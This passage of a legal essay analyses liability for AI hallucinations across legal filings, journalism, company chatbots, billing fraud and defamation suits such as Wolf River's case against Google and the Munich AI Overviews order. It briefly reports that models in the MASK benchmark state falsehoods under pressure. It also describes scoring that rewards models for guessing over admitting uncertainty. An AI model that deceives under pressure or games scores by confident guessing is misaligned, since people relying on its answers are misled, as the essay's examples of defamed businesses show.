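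Specialist legal tools make that belief more understandable but still unsafe. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. In *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision quoted in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*, the Sixth Circuit said that a lawyer's duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use."

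### What the number of cases suggests about deterrence

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting rulings for his *AI Hallucination Cases* database in April 2025. It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and leaves out mere accusations by an opponent. Its total is not a count of lawyers because it includes people who represent themselves.

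MPR News (2025) reported 206 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings in July 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 by November 23, 2026. The publicity around *Mata* and two years of fines did not stop these filings. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem was getting worse.

The quarterly figures have since fallen. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of about 19% from first to third. By late November he had logged 117 in the fourth quarter, on pace for about 200 for the full quarter, although decisions he finds later could raise the figure. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI tools and, according to Robert, does not consider hallucinations a major problem in the courts.

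Sanctions may have contributed, but the totals cannot show how much. Lawyers have probably used AI more each year, so the share of AI-assisted filings with fake cases may have fallen faster than the count. But some errors have become harder to find. *Fletcher* notes that models now often attribute a false quotation to a real case, and an opponent who only confirms that the case exists will miss the false quotation.

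Small fines might deter few people because checking a brief can cost more than the expected fine. Suppose checking takes three hours and costs a lawyer $900 in lost time, while an unchecked brief has a 2% chance of leading to a $5,000 fine. The expected fine is $100. With these invented numbers, a lawyer who cared only about money would start checking when the fine reached $45,000. Public embarrassment, lost clients and a threat to the lawyer's license can easily be worse than a $45,000 fine.

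Manasco reasoned similarly. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* quotes her as saying that fabricated authority requires more accountability than "the reprimands and modest fines that have become common." She removed the three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* criticizes the ruling and argues for sanctions better matched to the conduct, partly to protect litigants. The criticism has some force because removing a lawyer also harms the client, who did nothing wrong and has to find another lawyer who knows the case.

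Other courts have also imposed severe penalties. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports. The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over an error-filled submission, according to *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026). But severe penalties cannot deter someone who does not expect to be wrong, which may be why better tools have helped more.

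### Journalists who print a model's claim

Suppose a reporter asks a chatbot about Senator Pruitt, and the newspaper prints the chatbot's false answer that a court convicted him of fraud. Attributing the claim to the chatbot would not by itself protect the newspaper, because American law generally treats people who repeat a defamatory statement as if they had made it. An article reporting that a chatbot had invented the conviction would be different, because readers would learn that the accusation was false.

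Pruitt would have to show that the reporter or an editor seriously doubted the accusation. He could compare the chatbot's output to the unverified anonymous phone call in *St. Amant*, since the reporter cannot find out what the output is based on. But the reporter may have used the chatbot for months and found it accurate, which would support an honest belief in the accusation, just as St. Amant's acquaintance with his informant supported his belief in what the informant told him.

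The newspaper might also compare the chatbot to a wire service. Many American courts let a local newspaper reprint a story from a reputable news agency without investigating it, if nothing in the story suggests an error. That defense depends on the agency's reputation for checking facts, so it is unlikely to cover a chatbot that carries a warning about mistakes and whose answers no editor has reviewed.

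Knowing that chatbots hallucinate probably does not make a reporter reckless. That general knowledge was not enough to show that OpenAI was reckless in *Walters*, and a reporter usually knows less about the error rate than the developer does. A reporter becomes reckless by printing a particular answer despite having a specific reason to doubt it. If Riehl had published ChatGPT's accusation after finding that its case number belonged to an unrelated case, Walters would have had a strong argument that Riehl acted with actual malice. Schwartz had a similar reason to doubt ChatGPT when he could not find *Varghese*.

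A reporter's experience with a chatbot's answers to one kind of question could also matter. If the chatbot had invented convictions for four of the last five politicians the reporter asked about, printing its accusation against a sixth without checking it would look like relying on an informant known to lie. If the chatbot linked to a court record and the reporter did not open it, that would be careless, but *Harte-Hanks* requires more than a failure to investigate. Pruitt would need evidence that the reporter avoided the link for fear that the record would contradict the story.

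No court had settled these points by March 2026. In a short article for the Dallas Bar Association (2026), the media lawyer Marc Fuller wrote that it was still an open question what counts as actual malice or negligence in repeating hallucinated output. He expects claims against people who repeat it to fit existing law more naturally than claims against AI companies. That seems right, because the reporter is an identifiable person who chose to print particular words. If Pruitt were a roofer, his case would be easier still, because he could rely on the reporter's carelessness in not checking the court record.

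Editors may not know that a model wrote what they are printing. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran a syndicated summer reading list that credited real authors with books that did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI and not checked the results. If the list had contained a false accusation, the bring-home requirement would have meant that a court had to consider the editors' doubts separately from the writer's. The editors could have been careless in accepting the list even if they had no doubts about it.

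### Company chatbots

A customer-service chatbot usually answers without an employee reading the reply first. The best-known ruling on such a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after his grandmother's death and was told he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada did not allow such claims after travel and refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission."

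Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, which makes a business liable for a false statement if it owed the customer a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The correct policy was elsewhere on Air Canada's website, and the chatbot's answer linked to it. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

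Moffatt did not have to show that anyone at Air Canada doubted the chatbot's answer. If he had needed to, he would probably have lost, because there was no evidence of earlier complaints or test results. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to recklessness, but it rejects the idea that a company can avoid responsibility for a chatbot's words because no employee chose them.

The evidence does not establish that the chatbot hallucinated, although PYMNTS treats the case as one about AI hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it in November 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT. The chatbot may have followed a script that someone had written incorrectly. Whether the error came from a script or an AI model did not affect liability for negligence, but it could decide a recklessness case, because a script has a human author whose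 knowledge the plaintiff can investigate.

Later rulings on company chatbots have mostly concerned harm to other people's reputations. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely stated on X that Campact, a German campaign group, was funded by taxpayers. The court treated the statement as the company's own. A court can order a company to stop repeating a falsehood without proof of recklessness, so this decision too is mainly about who is responsible for the statement.

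Disputes with customers are often too small to reach a court. In April 2025 a support bot for Cursor, an AI coding tool, invented a rule that limited subscribers to one device. Some customers canceled before the company apologized. If a company learns that its chatbot is giving customers a wrong answer about money and does not correct it, a customer who relied on the answer could allege fraud as well as negligence.

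### Advertised hallucination rates

A company can also make false claims about its AI system's accuracy. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarized patients' records for at least four major Texas hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals.

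Pieces paid no fine and denied that it had done anything wrong or misstated its error rate. It agreed that for five years it would either explain how it defined and calculated any such figure in its marketing or have an independent auditor confirm the figure. It also had to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the rate was false or whether anyone at Pieces had doubted it.

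To be 95% confident that the true rate of severe errors is below one in 100,000, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 representative summaries and find no severe errors. A company that checked 10,000 and found none could claim only that the rate was probably below three in 10,000, a limit 30 times higher. The definition of "severe" matters just as much, because a company can lower its rate by counting fewer errors as severe.

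An advertised rate is also easier to judge under the fraud test than a chatbot's answer. Employees choose the number, approve the advertisement and intend customers to rely on it. If they know they tested only 10,000 summaries, they know they lack the basis the number implies. That is enough under section 526, even if they hope the rate turns out to be right.

The Federal Trade Commission brought a comparable case in April 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the commission said independent testing had found only 53% on general text. The commission's final order that August barred the company from making such claims without reliable evidence. The commission can act against deceptive advertising without proving recklessness, but a gap that large between advertised and tested accuracy would be useful evidence in a fraud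 case if someone at the company had seen the lower figure or knew that nobody had tested the tool on general text.

### AI-written bills and certifications

A business that submits a false bill to the government can be liable under the False Claims Act if it acted with actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. No court appears to have decided a case under the Act over text that a language model invented, but older cases show how the Act could apply.

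*United States v. Krizek* (1997) is the closest case on unreviewed billing. George Krizek, a psychiatrist in Washington, left his Medicare and Medicaid bills to his wife and another employee, who often assumed that a session had lasted about 50 minutes. On some days the bills added up to more than 24 hours of treatment. A federal appeals court found reckless disregard, noting that Krizek had completely failed to review bills submitted on his behalf. A clinic that submits AI-written billing codes without reading them would be in a similar position if the totals were obviously impossible.

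Suppose a clinic uses AI to write up patient visits and files 50,000 Medicare claims a year from the notes. An internal audit finds that 2% of the notes describe an examination that never took place, which means about 1,000 false claims a year. If the clinic keeps filing after it learns this, whether it is reckless under *SuperValu* depends on whether the risk is substantial and unjustifiable. Its doctors could confirm each examination in a few seconds, so the time saved by not checking does not justify the risk, even if the clinic argues that any given claim is 98% likely to be accurate.

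If 1,000 false claims each overcharged Medicare by $40, the government would lose $40,000, which the Act would triple to $120,000. The Act also carries a civil penalty of at least about $14,000 per claim, which could in theory add $14 million, although a court might reduce the total as an excessive fine.

A clinic that canceled the audit because early results looked bad would count as deliberately ignorant. A clinic that had never heard of any errors and reviewed a reasonable sample of notes would have a good defense. If that clinic later discovers an overpayment, it generally has to report and return the money within 60 days. Knowingly keeping the money can violate the Act even if the original bill was an honest mistake.

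Software companies can be liable for claims that their customers submit. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which sells electronic health records software, agreed to pay $155 million to settle allegations that it had obtained a required certification dishonestly. The government alleged that the company had programmed in only the 16 drug codes the certification test required, although the software was supposed to retrieve any code from a complete database. Doctors who bought the software unknowingly made false claims for government incentive payments. An AI vendor that tuned its system to pass a government accuracy test, knowing that it failed on ordinary records, could face a similar allegation.

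In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of a fee of about A$440,000 to the Australian government after a researcher found invented references and a made-up court quotation in its report. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work and maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. Under the American statute, the government would have to show that a claim for payment was false in a way that mattered to its decision to pay, and that someone at the firm was at least reckless about whether the claim was false. An invoice certifying that staff had verified every source would be a much clearer basis for a case than one that only listed hours worked.

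### Checks a deployer should be able to show

How much checking an AI system's statements need should depend on the harm a false one could do. If a chatbot gives 10,000 answers about a shop's opening hours and 1% are wrong, 100 customers may waste a trip, and it would make little sense for an employee to approve every answer. But a person like Pruitt can lose his business over one invented fraud conviction. The table lists, as a suggestion, what a deployer should be able to prove for each kind of statement. The duties behind it come from different areas of law, and no court has adopted the table as a standard.

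| Statement | Check | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours or product details | Compare a regular sample of answers with the company's own information | Dates, sample size and errors corrected |
| Prices, refunds or company policy | Answer only from the current policy, and test again whenever the policy changes | The policy version in use and the test results |
| Legal citation | Open the decision in an independent database and confirm the quotation and the holding | The name of the person who read it |
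| Accusation against a named person | Find the original document and ask the person for a response; publish nothing if no source exists | A copy of the document and notes of the contact |
| Bill or certification to the government | Compare it with the underlying record before submission, and audit a sample | Audit results and any money returned |
| Advertised accuracy rate | Test representative uses with a sample large enough to support the figure | The definition of an error, the method and the full results |

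The check has to be independent of the model. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, but this was not an independent check because ChatGPT had invented the case. A second AI system can help find errors, but it may repeat the falsehood if it was trained on the same inaccurate web page or uses the same faulty search result. For an accusation or a legal citation, someone should check the original document.

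A deployer should also decide in advance what happens when a check fails. If an employee cannot find a cited case, the citation has to come out of the brief unless someone else finds the case. If a reporter cannot find a conviction, the newspaper should hold the story. A deployer that ignores a failed check is legally worse off than before the check, because the record then shows that someone had a specific reason for doubt.

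Someone also needs to be clearly responsible for the final version. Reeves inserted citations that Cranford assumed he had checked, and Lunsford assumed that both had done their jobs. A simple log of who checked each citation would have revealed the missing checks before filing. It would also have given an honest lawyer better evidence for the judge than a law firm's AI policy.

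## When a claim can succeed without recklessness

If Alan Pruitt is a roofer and not a senator, he can usually win damages without proving that anyone at the developer doubted the accusation. He has to show that a reasonably careful developer would have prevented the accusation and that it harmed him. A German court could order the developer to stop making the statement whether or not the developer was at fault, but that order would not award him damages.

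### Wolf River Electric's claim against Google

*LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* may test negligence more directly than any other American case. The plaintiff is a Minnesota solar installer that does business as Wolf River Electric. The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) alleges that around September 2, 2024, employees found a Google AI Overview stating that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices, including high-pressure tactics and hidden fees. Wolf River says the attorney general never sued it.

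The Overview cited four web pages. Two, a 2022 notice from the attorney general and a local news story, concerned a real lawsuit against other solar companies and lenders. According to the complaint, neither mentions Wolf River. The other two were a customer review and a *Star Tribune* article about homeowners who had paid hidden fees for solar panels. The complaint denies that the article reported a lawsuit against Wolf River, but its paragraphs on the article do not deny that the article mentions the company. Google's system may have combined an article about Wolf River with a lawsuit against somebody else. If so, Google might defend some of the remarks about customer complaints as substantially true, but that defense would not cover the remarks about a lawsuit.

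Google's search box also suggested phrases such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement." People who chose that one read that the state had sued several solar lenders, including Wolf River, which makes no loans. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that former customers told the company they had backed out after Google searches showed them reports of a settlement with the attorney general. One customer canceled a $150,000 contract in March 2025, even after the chief executive explained that the reports were false.

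In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Eugene Volokh considers this case considerably stronger than earlier ones because the plaintiff, unlike Walters, seems not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses.

Accounts of the case put the damages at either $24.7 million or more than $100 million. Both figures come from Wolf River but measure different things. In a letter served with the complaint in March 2025, the company put its loss for 2024 alone at $24.7 million. In disclosures that June, it estimated its damages at about $110 million to $210 million. No court has tested either figure. Reaching $24.7 million would take about 165 canceled contracts at $150,000 each, and more if the court counted only lost profit.

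The letter also claimed presumed damages, which require no evidence of harm. Wolf River is unlikely to recover those by proving only negligence, because a state lawsuit over deceptive sales is probably a matter of public concern, and under *Gertz* it would then have to prove actual malice. It therefore needs its customer records, as evidence of harm, more than it would if it could prove recklessness.

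Because of the $24.7 million letter, the case will proceed in state court. Google could move it to federal court because the parties came from different states and more than $75,000 was at stake, but it had to do so within 30 days of when it could tell that the case qualified. Google moved the case on June 9, 2025. On January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan held that Google could tell from the letter on March 14 and had therefore acted almost two months late, and he sent the case back to the state court in Ramsey County. He did not consider whether Google was careless, and no ruling on that question appears to have been published since.

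Negligence may not be the standard. In *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co.* (1985), the Minnesota Supreme Court let private individuals sue the press for negligence but required corporations to prove actual malice when a media defendant shows that the statement concerns a matter of legitimate public interest in the area where it appeared. Google could argue that it is a media defendant and that Minnesotans have such an interest in how solar companies treat customers. Wolf River could reply that a search company's software is nothing like a newspaper investigating a local business. If Google won on this point, Wolf River would have to prove at least recklessness, though Pruitt, suing in his own name, would not face that requirement.

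### Volokh's argument for negligent design

A plaintiff who needs to prove only negligence still has to show what the company should have done differently. In "Large Libel Models?", Volokh suggests asking whether the company designed its program carelessly, as a court might ask about the design of a ladder or a car. In design cases, plaintiffs usually point to a *reasonable alternative design*, a practical change that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost.

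In one of Volokh's examples, a chatbot writes that a newspaper accused someone of a crime and invents a quotation from the newspaper. The developer could add software that searches real sources for the quotation before the user sees it. This would work even if nobody understood why the model invented it. Unlike Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal, a duty to make this check would apply before anyone complained.

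A similar design could have helped Wolf River. Before showing an accusation against a named business, the system would compare the sentence with its cited pages and drop it if none supports it. In this case, the system would have to check whether any page reports that the attorney general sued Wolf River. Finding the company's name would not be enough, because the *Star Tribune* article may contain it.

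This check could also remove a lot of accurate information. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) describes an analysis of AI Overviews by the startup Oumi for the *New York Times*. The Overviews were right 91% of the time, but the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 910 would be correct, but about 510 of those would fail a strict comparison with their sources. A jury is unlikely to find that a reasonable company would discard more than half of its correct answers to everyday questions, such as how long to cook something or where a train station is.

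The design is easier to defend if it covers only accusations against named people and businesses, because errors there do much more harm and fewer answers are at risk. The system could also search again before deleting a sentence, so that it keeps true accusations with bad citations. An expert for the plaintiff would need to test the design on a large sample and report how many false accusations it stops, how many true ones it removes and how long it delays each answer. Walters offered no such evidence, so the Georgia court heard only OpenAI's expert on what was feasible.

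The plaintiff must also show that the alternative design would have stopped the statement that caused the harm. This is easier for Wolf River than for Pruitt. Wolf River can compare an Overview with four identifiable pages, but a chatbot that answers from its training alone cites no sources, so Pruitt has nothing to compare. His expert might propose a design in which the chatbot doesn't accuse anyone of a crime unless it finds a court record or a news report. That design would probably have prevented the accusation against him, even if no one had predicted it.

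What counts as reasonable can change quickly. A check that was slow and unreliable in 2023 may be cheap now, so a court should ask what was practical when the statement appeared. Evidence that the company had built such a check and turned it off to save money would be particularly damaging. A plaintiff would not need to prove that the manager who turned it off doubted any particular answer.

### Bambauer's doubts about a duty of care

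Negligence also requires a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to be careful toward the person who was harmed. Judges usually decide whether a duty exists before a jury considers what the defendant did. In "Negligent AI Speech: Some Thoughts About Duty" (2023), the law professor Jane Bambauer doubts that courts should readily recognize a duty for AI speech. People have always given each other a great deal of bad advice and wrong information, and most of it creates no legal liability.

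The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) illustrates the tradition behind her doubts. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia. Both needed liver transplants, and they sued the publisher over information they said was wrong. The court held that the book's ideas were not a product under strict liability law and that the publisher had no duty to investigate their accuracy. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer deserves the same treatment, since it is also information that users can act on or ignore.

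The comparison with an encyclopedia publisher is imperfect because the publisher did not write the encyclopedia, while a court that follows Volokh would regard the developer as having built the system that composed the answer. A chatbot also answers one user's particular question, sometimes as a doctor or lawyer would, so the user may reasonably rely on it more than on a general reference book.

Bambauer's doubts affect Pruitt's claim less than that of the homeowner who asked about him. Defamation law already requires care toward the person a statement describes, and *Gertz* allows states to enforce that obligation for private plaintiffs. The homeowner's complaint is about bad information, which led the homeowner to pay a more expensive roofer. American courts allow such claims mainly against businesses that supply information to guide others in their transactions, and usually only when the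 user justifiably relied on it. A contractor-referral website seems to fit that description better than a general-purpose chatbot.

### The Munich order against Google

German courts can forbid a false statement without finding anyone at fault. The Munich regional court did so on May 28, 2026, in case 26 O 869/26 (LG München I, 2026). A publishing house and one of its subsidiaries had complained about AI Overviews that appeared when someone searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for a scam, a combination Google's search box had suggested. One Overview began by confirming that the shop was known for dubious business practices, then listed the supposed signs of the scam and advised readers what to do.

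The court relied on a provision of the German Civil Code that lets people demand an end to interference with their rights, even if the person causing it is not at fault. The main question was therefore whether Google had made the statements itself or had only helped users find what others had written.

The court regarded the Overviews as Google's own statements because they presented the search results in new words and a new structure and, more importantly, made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The system had confused the publishers with other companies, and the first source it listed, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, did not concern the publishers. The court added that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, so Google had to answer for the results.

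Google relied on two decisions by Germany's highest civil court. In 2018, that court applied the notice rule for ordinary search results, which covers only obvious violations. In 2013, it held Google responsible for autocomplete suggestions, but generally only after Google knew of a possible violation. The Munich court found both cases different. A search engine cannot easily check the facts behind billions of other people's pages, but Google can compare an Overview with the pages it summarizes. People also need search engines, but not the summaries, to use the internet.

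The judges had another reason not to limit Google's responsibility to obvious violations. The linked websites had never made the false claims, so the publishers could not sue them. If Google also had no duty to act unless the falsehood was obvious, nobody would have to correct a statement that took some research to disprove.

Google also argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court compared an Overview to a front-page headline, which can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. The summary made sense on its own and gave readers no reason to look further. An American court following *Walters* might give more weight to what users know, at least if a warning appeared beside the answer.

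The court suggested that Google might have to check a statement only after someone complains, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained. Their lawyers wrote to Google on February 2, 2026. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that email address and directed them to an online form. They used the form, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. The court observed that Google had not compared the Overview with its sources even after the warnings.

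The court issued the order even though, by the time of the decision, searches produced different text that warned readers not to confuse the publishers with one of the dubious companies. Google had not given a binding promise to pay a penalty if the claims returned, and the court could not rule out that the algorithms would produce them again. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation. Fault does matter at that stage, because German courts impose such fines only for culpable violations, including negligent ones. Google could therefore argue that it had done everything reasonable to prevent a repetition.

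The court did not grant all of the publishers' requests. It refused to ban a claim that they worked with a certain debt collector, because the claim was not damaging enough to make Google prove it true and the publishers had not shown it to be false. It also rejected a request concerning words that appeared in neither Overview. Google had the burden of proving that the damaging factual claims were true. American law is much harder on plaintiffs in this respect. For example, when the press reports on a matter of public concern, the plaintiff has to prove that the statement is false.

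Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal and that Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors." No appeal ruling appears to have been published. The May decision is an interim injunction, which a court can grant without a full trial, on evidence such as sworn statements. It awards no damages. German law generally requires at least negligence for damages, so a German company in Wolf River's position that wanted compensation for canceled contracts would face some of the same questions as Wolf River.

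### Other German rulings on AI output

The Hamburg regional court had reached a similar result eight months earlier with much less explanation. Its order of September 23, 2025 (LG Hamburg, 2025) concerned the post about the campaign group Campact from Grok's account on X. The post listed German organizations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding and said that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. xAI had an opportunity to respond but offered nothing to show that the claim was true, so the court treated it as false and banned it without a hearing.

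The court held that xAI had at least adopted the statement by presenting it on an account it operated. The court also rejected the idea that users discount what an AI system writes. Grok describes its answers as based on facts, so the court expected users to give them particular weight.

Both courts held the company responsible for text that no employee wrote, but the Hamburg court's reasoning depends more on the setting. A public account resembles a newspaper page with the operator's name at the top, but a private chat does not. A plaintiff in Pruitt's position might therefore do better with the Munich court's argument that the system composed a new statement. That argument is strongest for a product that summarizes sources, because the company can check the summary against them.

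A Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews four days after the Munich decision. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company sought to ban summaries that named cheaper imitations of its brands. The defendant was a Dublin-based search operator, evidently Google. The court refused because it found that the operator had only created the technical conditions for presenting what others had written, and had neither steered the content of the summaries nor used the trademarks in its own commercial communication.

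The two descriptions of Google's role are hard to reconcile completely, but the decisions do not directly conflict. The Berlin case concerned whether Google had "used" a trademark, which requires active conduct and control under EU law. The summaries in that case also drew on websites that did compare the perfumes, whereas none of the sources in the Munich case contained the damaging connection. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, concludes that a provider loses the special protections of search engines and hosts once readers understand the output as the provider's own statement. A higher court will probably have to decide when readers understand it that way.

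An American plaintiff could not easily get an order like these. American courts generally refuse to ban speech before a trial because they regard this as a prior restraint, but many will forbid a defendant to repeat a particular statement after a court has found it false and defamatory. Wolf River could ask for such an order at the end of its case, while a German company in its position could have one within months.

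### Duties of truthfulness

Some scholars would go beyond protecting reputations and require AI systems to be truthful. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, introduced the term *negligent falsehood* for a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false when it should have been feasible for the AI system to understand this.

To call a statement a lie, one must know what the speaker believed, and it is unclear how to establish that for a language model. The definition avoids this difficulty because an evaluator can more easily ask how often statements of a certain kind are false and whether a system with those abilities could have recognized the problem. The accusation against Pruitt would meet the definition if the system had no source for it and could have detected that, even if no manager doubted it. The standard therefore avoids the search for a responsible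 person that the bring-home requirement imposes.

Besides a new kind of lawsuit, Evans and colleagues discussed bodies that would test systems before release and judge disputed statements afterward, and training methods that would make systems more truthful. They thought AI systems could reasonably face stricter standards than people, whom such standards might burden or silence. They also recognized that political interests could capture the bodies that decide what is true and use them for censorship.

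Later research has weakened one premise of the proposal, that lies are too hard to assess. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses neutral questions to find out what a model treats as true, then gives the model a reason to state something else. More capable models answered more accurately but were not generally more honest under pressure. So researchers can measure something close to lying, at least in a test. But such a test would not replace the standard that Evans and colleagues proposed, because a model that confidently invents a conviction for Pruitt may not contradict anything it treats as true.

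In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell examine whether the law already contains such a duty. They worry about *careless speech*, meaning plausible and confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. Each error may be small, but together they could gradually degrade what a society knows. Wachter and her colleagues find only limited duties to tell the truth in European law, mostly confined to particular sectors, and propose extending them to companies that provide language models.

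Their argument rests partly on the German autocomplete decision that Google later cited in Munich. If Google can be responsible for a suggested search term, it is easier to argue that a company should be responsible for a whole paragraph. The Munich court accepted a version of that argument two years later, but only for statements that harmed an identifiable business, and it did not impose a general duty to tell the truth.

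A broader duty would cover harms that defamation law ignores. A wrong date in a history answer, for example, damages nobody's reputation, and no single reader loses enough to sue, so private lawsuits could not enforce the duty. A regulator would have to decide which errors matter and what is true. That is manageable for court records and drug doses, but much harder for disputed history or economics. Wachter and her coauthors want open, democratic processes to help align models with the truth. They address who should take part, but not what to do when the majority is wrong.

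In the United States, such a duty would also face *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honors. A majority of the justices rejected the government's view that false statements lack constitutional protection simply because they are false. Laws against fraud and defamation are easier to defend constitutionally because they require a specific injury.

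European data protection law already contains a narrower duty of accuracy. Companies that process personal data must keep it accurate, and people can ask for corrections. In 2025 the privacy group noyb used this rule to complain to Norway's regulator about ChatGPT, which had falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his children. The Munich publishers could not rely on the rule because it protects only natural persons, but someone like Pruitt could.

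### Proposals that would change the fault standard

Legislators have proposed several liability rules for AI, but few mainly address false statements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three bills before the US Congress. It mentions a liability provision in only one, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

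| Proposal | What it would do about fault | Would it reach a false accusation against Pruitt? |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Make developers liable for unintended actions against third parties | Only if a false answer counts as an action |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before release of an advanced model, with no liability rule described | No |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Create a regulator but no binding federal safety standards, with no liability rule described | No |
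| AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 | Let people sue over defective AI products, including careless design | Probably, because its definition of harm includes injury to reputation |
| RISE Act, introduced in 2025 | Protect qualifying developers from suits over errors in tools that professionals use, except for recklessness and other serious misconduct | Rarely, and it would make suing harder |
| EU Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 | Make manufacturers of defective products, including software, liable without fault | No, because it covers injury, property damage and loss of data |

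Pruitt is a third party, and the developer did not intend to accuse him, so his claim fits the SAFE AI Act provision in those respects. But "action" more naturally describes a model breaking into a computer or transferring money than one making a statement. If Congress wanted the provision to cover statements, it would have to say so and specify what fault the plaintiff must prove. Under *Gertz*, a legislature cannot impose liability without fault for defaming a private person, at least on matters of public concern.

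The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, comes closest to writing Volokh's negligent-design argument into federal law. It would not remove the constitutional requirement of actual malice, so Senator Pruitt would gain little from it. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would instead generally protect developers that meet its disclosure rules from negligence claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI tool for a client. Plaintiffs would then have to prove recklessness in many cases where they now need to prove only negligence.

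The European directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It will matter to a patient injured by a faulty medical system, but not to a business like Wolf River that loses contracts. The European Commission separately proposed making fault easier to prove in AI cases, but abandoned that proposal in 2025.

### The free-speech objection

The main objection to all these rules is that, like notice-and-blocking, they would suppress true statements along with false ones. An AI developer could react more drastically than a newspaper, because it can block whole subjects at once. If accusations against businesses become expensive, the developer's easiest response is to stop its chatbot from discussing complaints about any business.

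The Munich court answered this objection by holding that an AI-generated opinion deserves less protection because it results from an algorithm and does not express anyone's conviction. The court also viewed offering the tool as mainly a business activity. But this answer leaves out readers' interests. A homeowner who wants to know whether a roofer is honest benefits from a true answer even if no one sincerely holds it, and American free-speech law gives considerable weight to what audiences want to read.

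A better response is to limit what the law demands. *Gertz* already accepts some loss of speech in negligence cases, partly because private people have fewer means of answering a falsehood and have not sought public attention. Wolf River could not find and correct everyone who had read the Overview. A negligence rule would not affect most AI answers if it covered only damaging factual claims about identifiable private parties, required proof of actual loss and called only for practical checks, and an order against one specific falsehood would affect even fewer.

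The loss is also smaller when the sources remain available. If Google removes an unsupported sentence about Wolf River, readers can still judge the newspaper article and customer reviews that appear below. If a newspaper drops a story, readers may have no other source. This argument is weaker for a chatbot that shows no sources, since a user who gets no answer may not look elsewhere. It is weakest for statements about public figures, because the actual malice rule exists to protect their critics.

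## How each standard changes the incentive to be calibrated

A liability rule suppresses some true statements along with the false ones. How many it suppresses depends on when the rule makes silence cheaper for a company than an answer. Machine learning researchers face nearly the same problem when they decide how to grade a model that replies "I don't know."

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of getting someone's birthday right, guessing earns it a tenth of a point on average, while answering "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring helps hallucinations persist through the training meant to remove them. In their comparison, a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that answers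 "I don't know" when it is unsure. Nine of the ten influential tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know," and the tenth gave partial credit.

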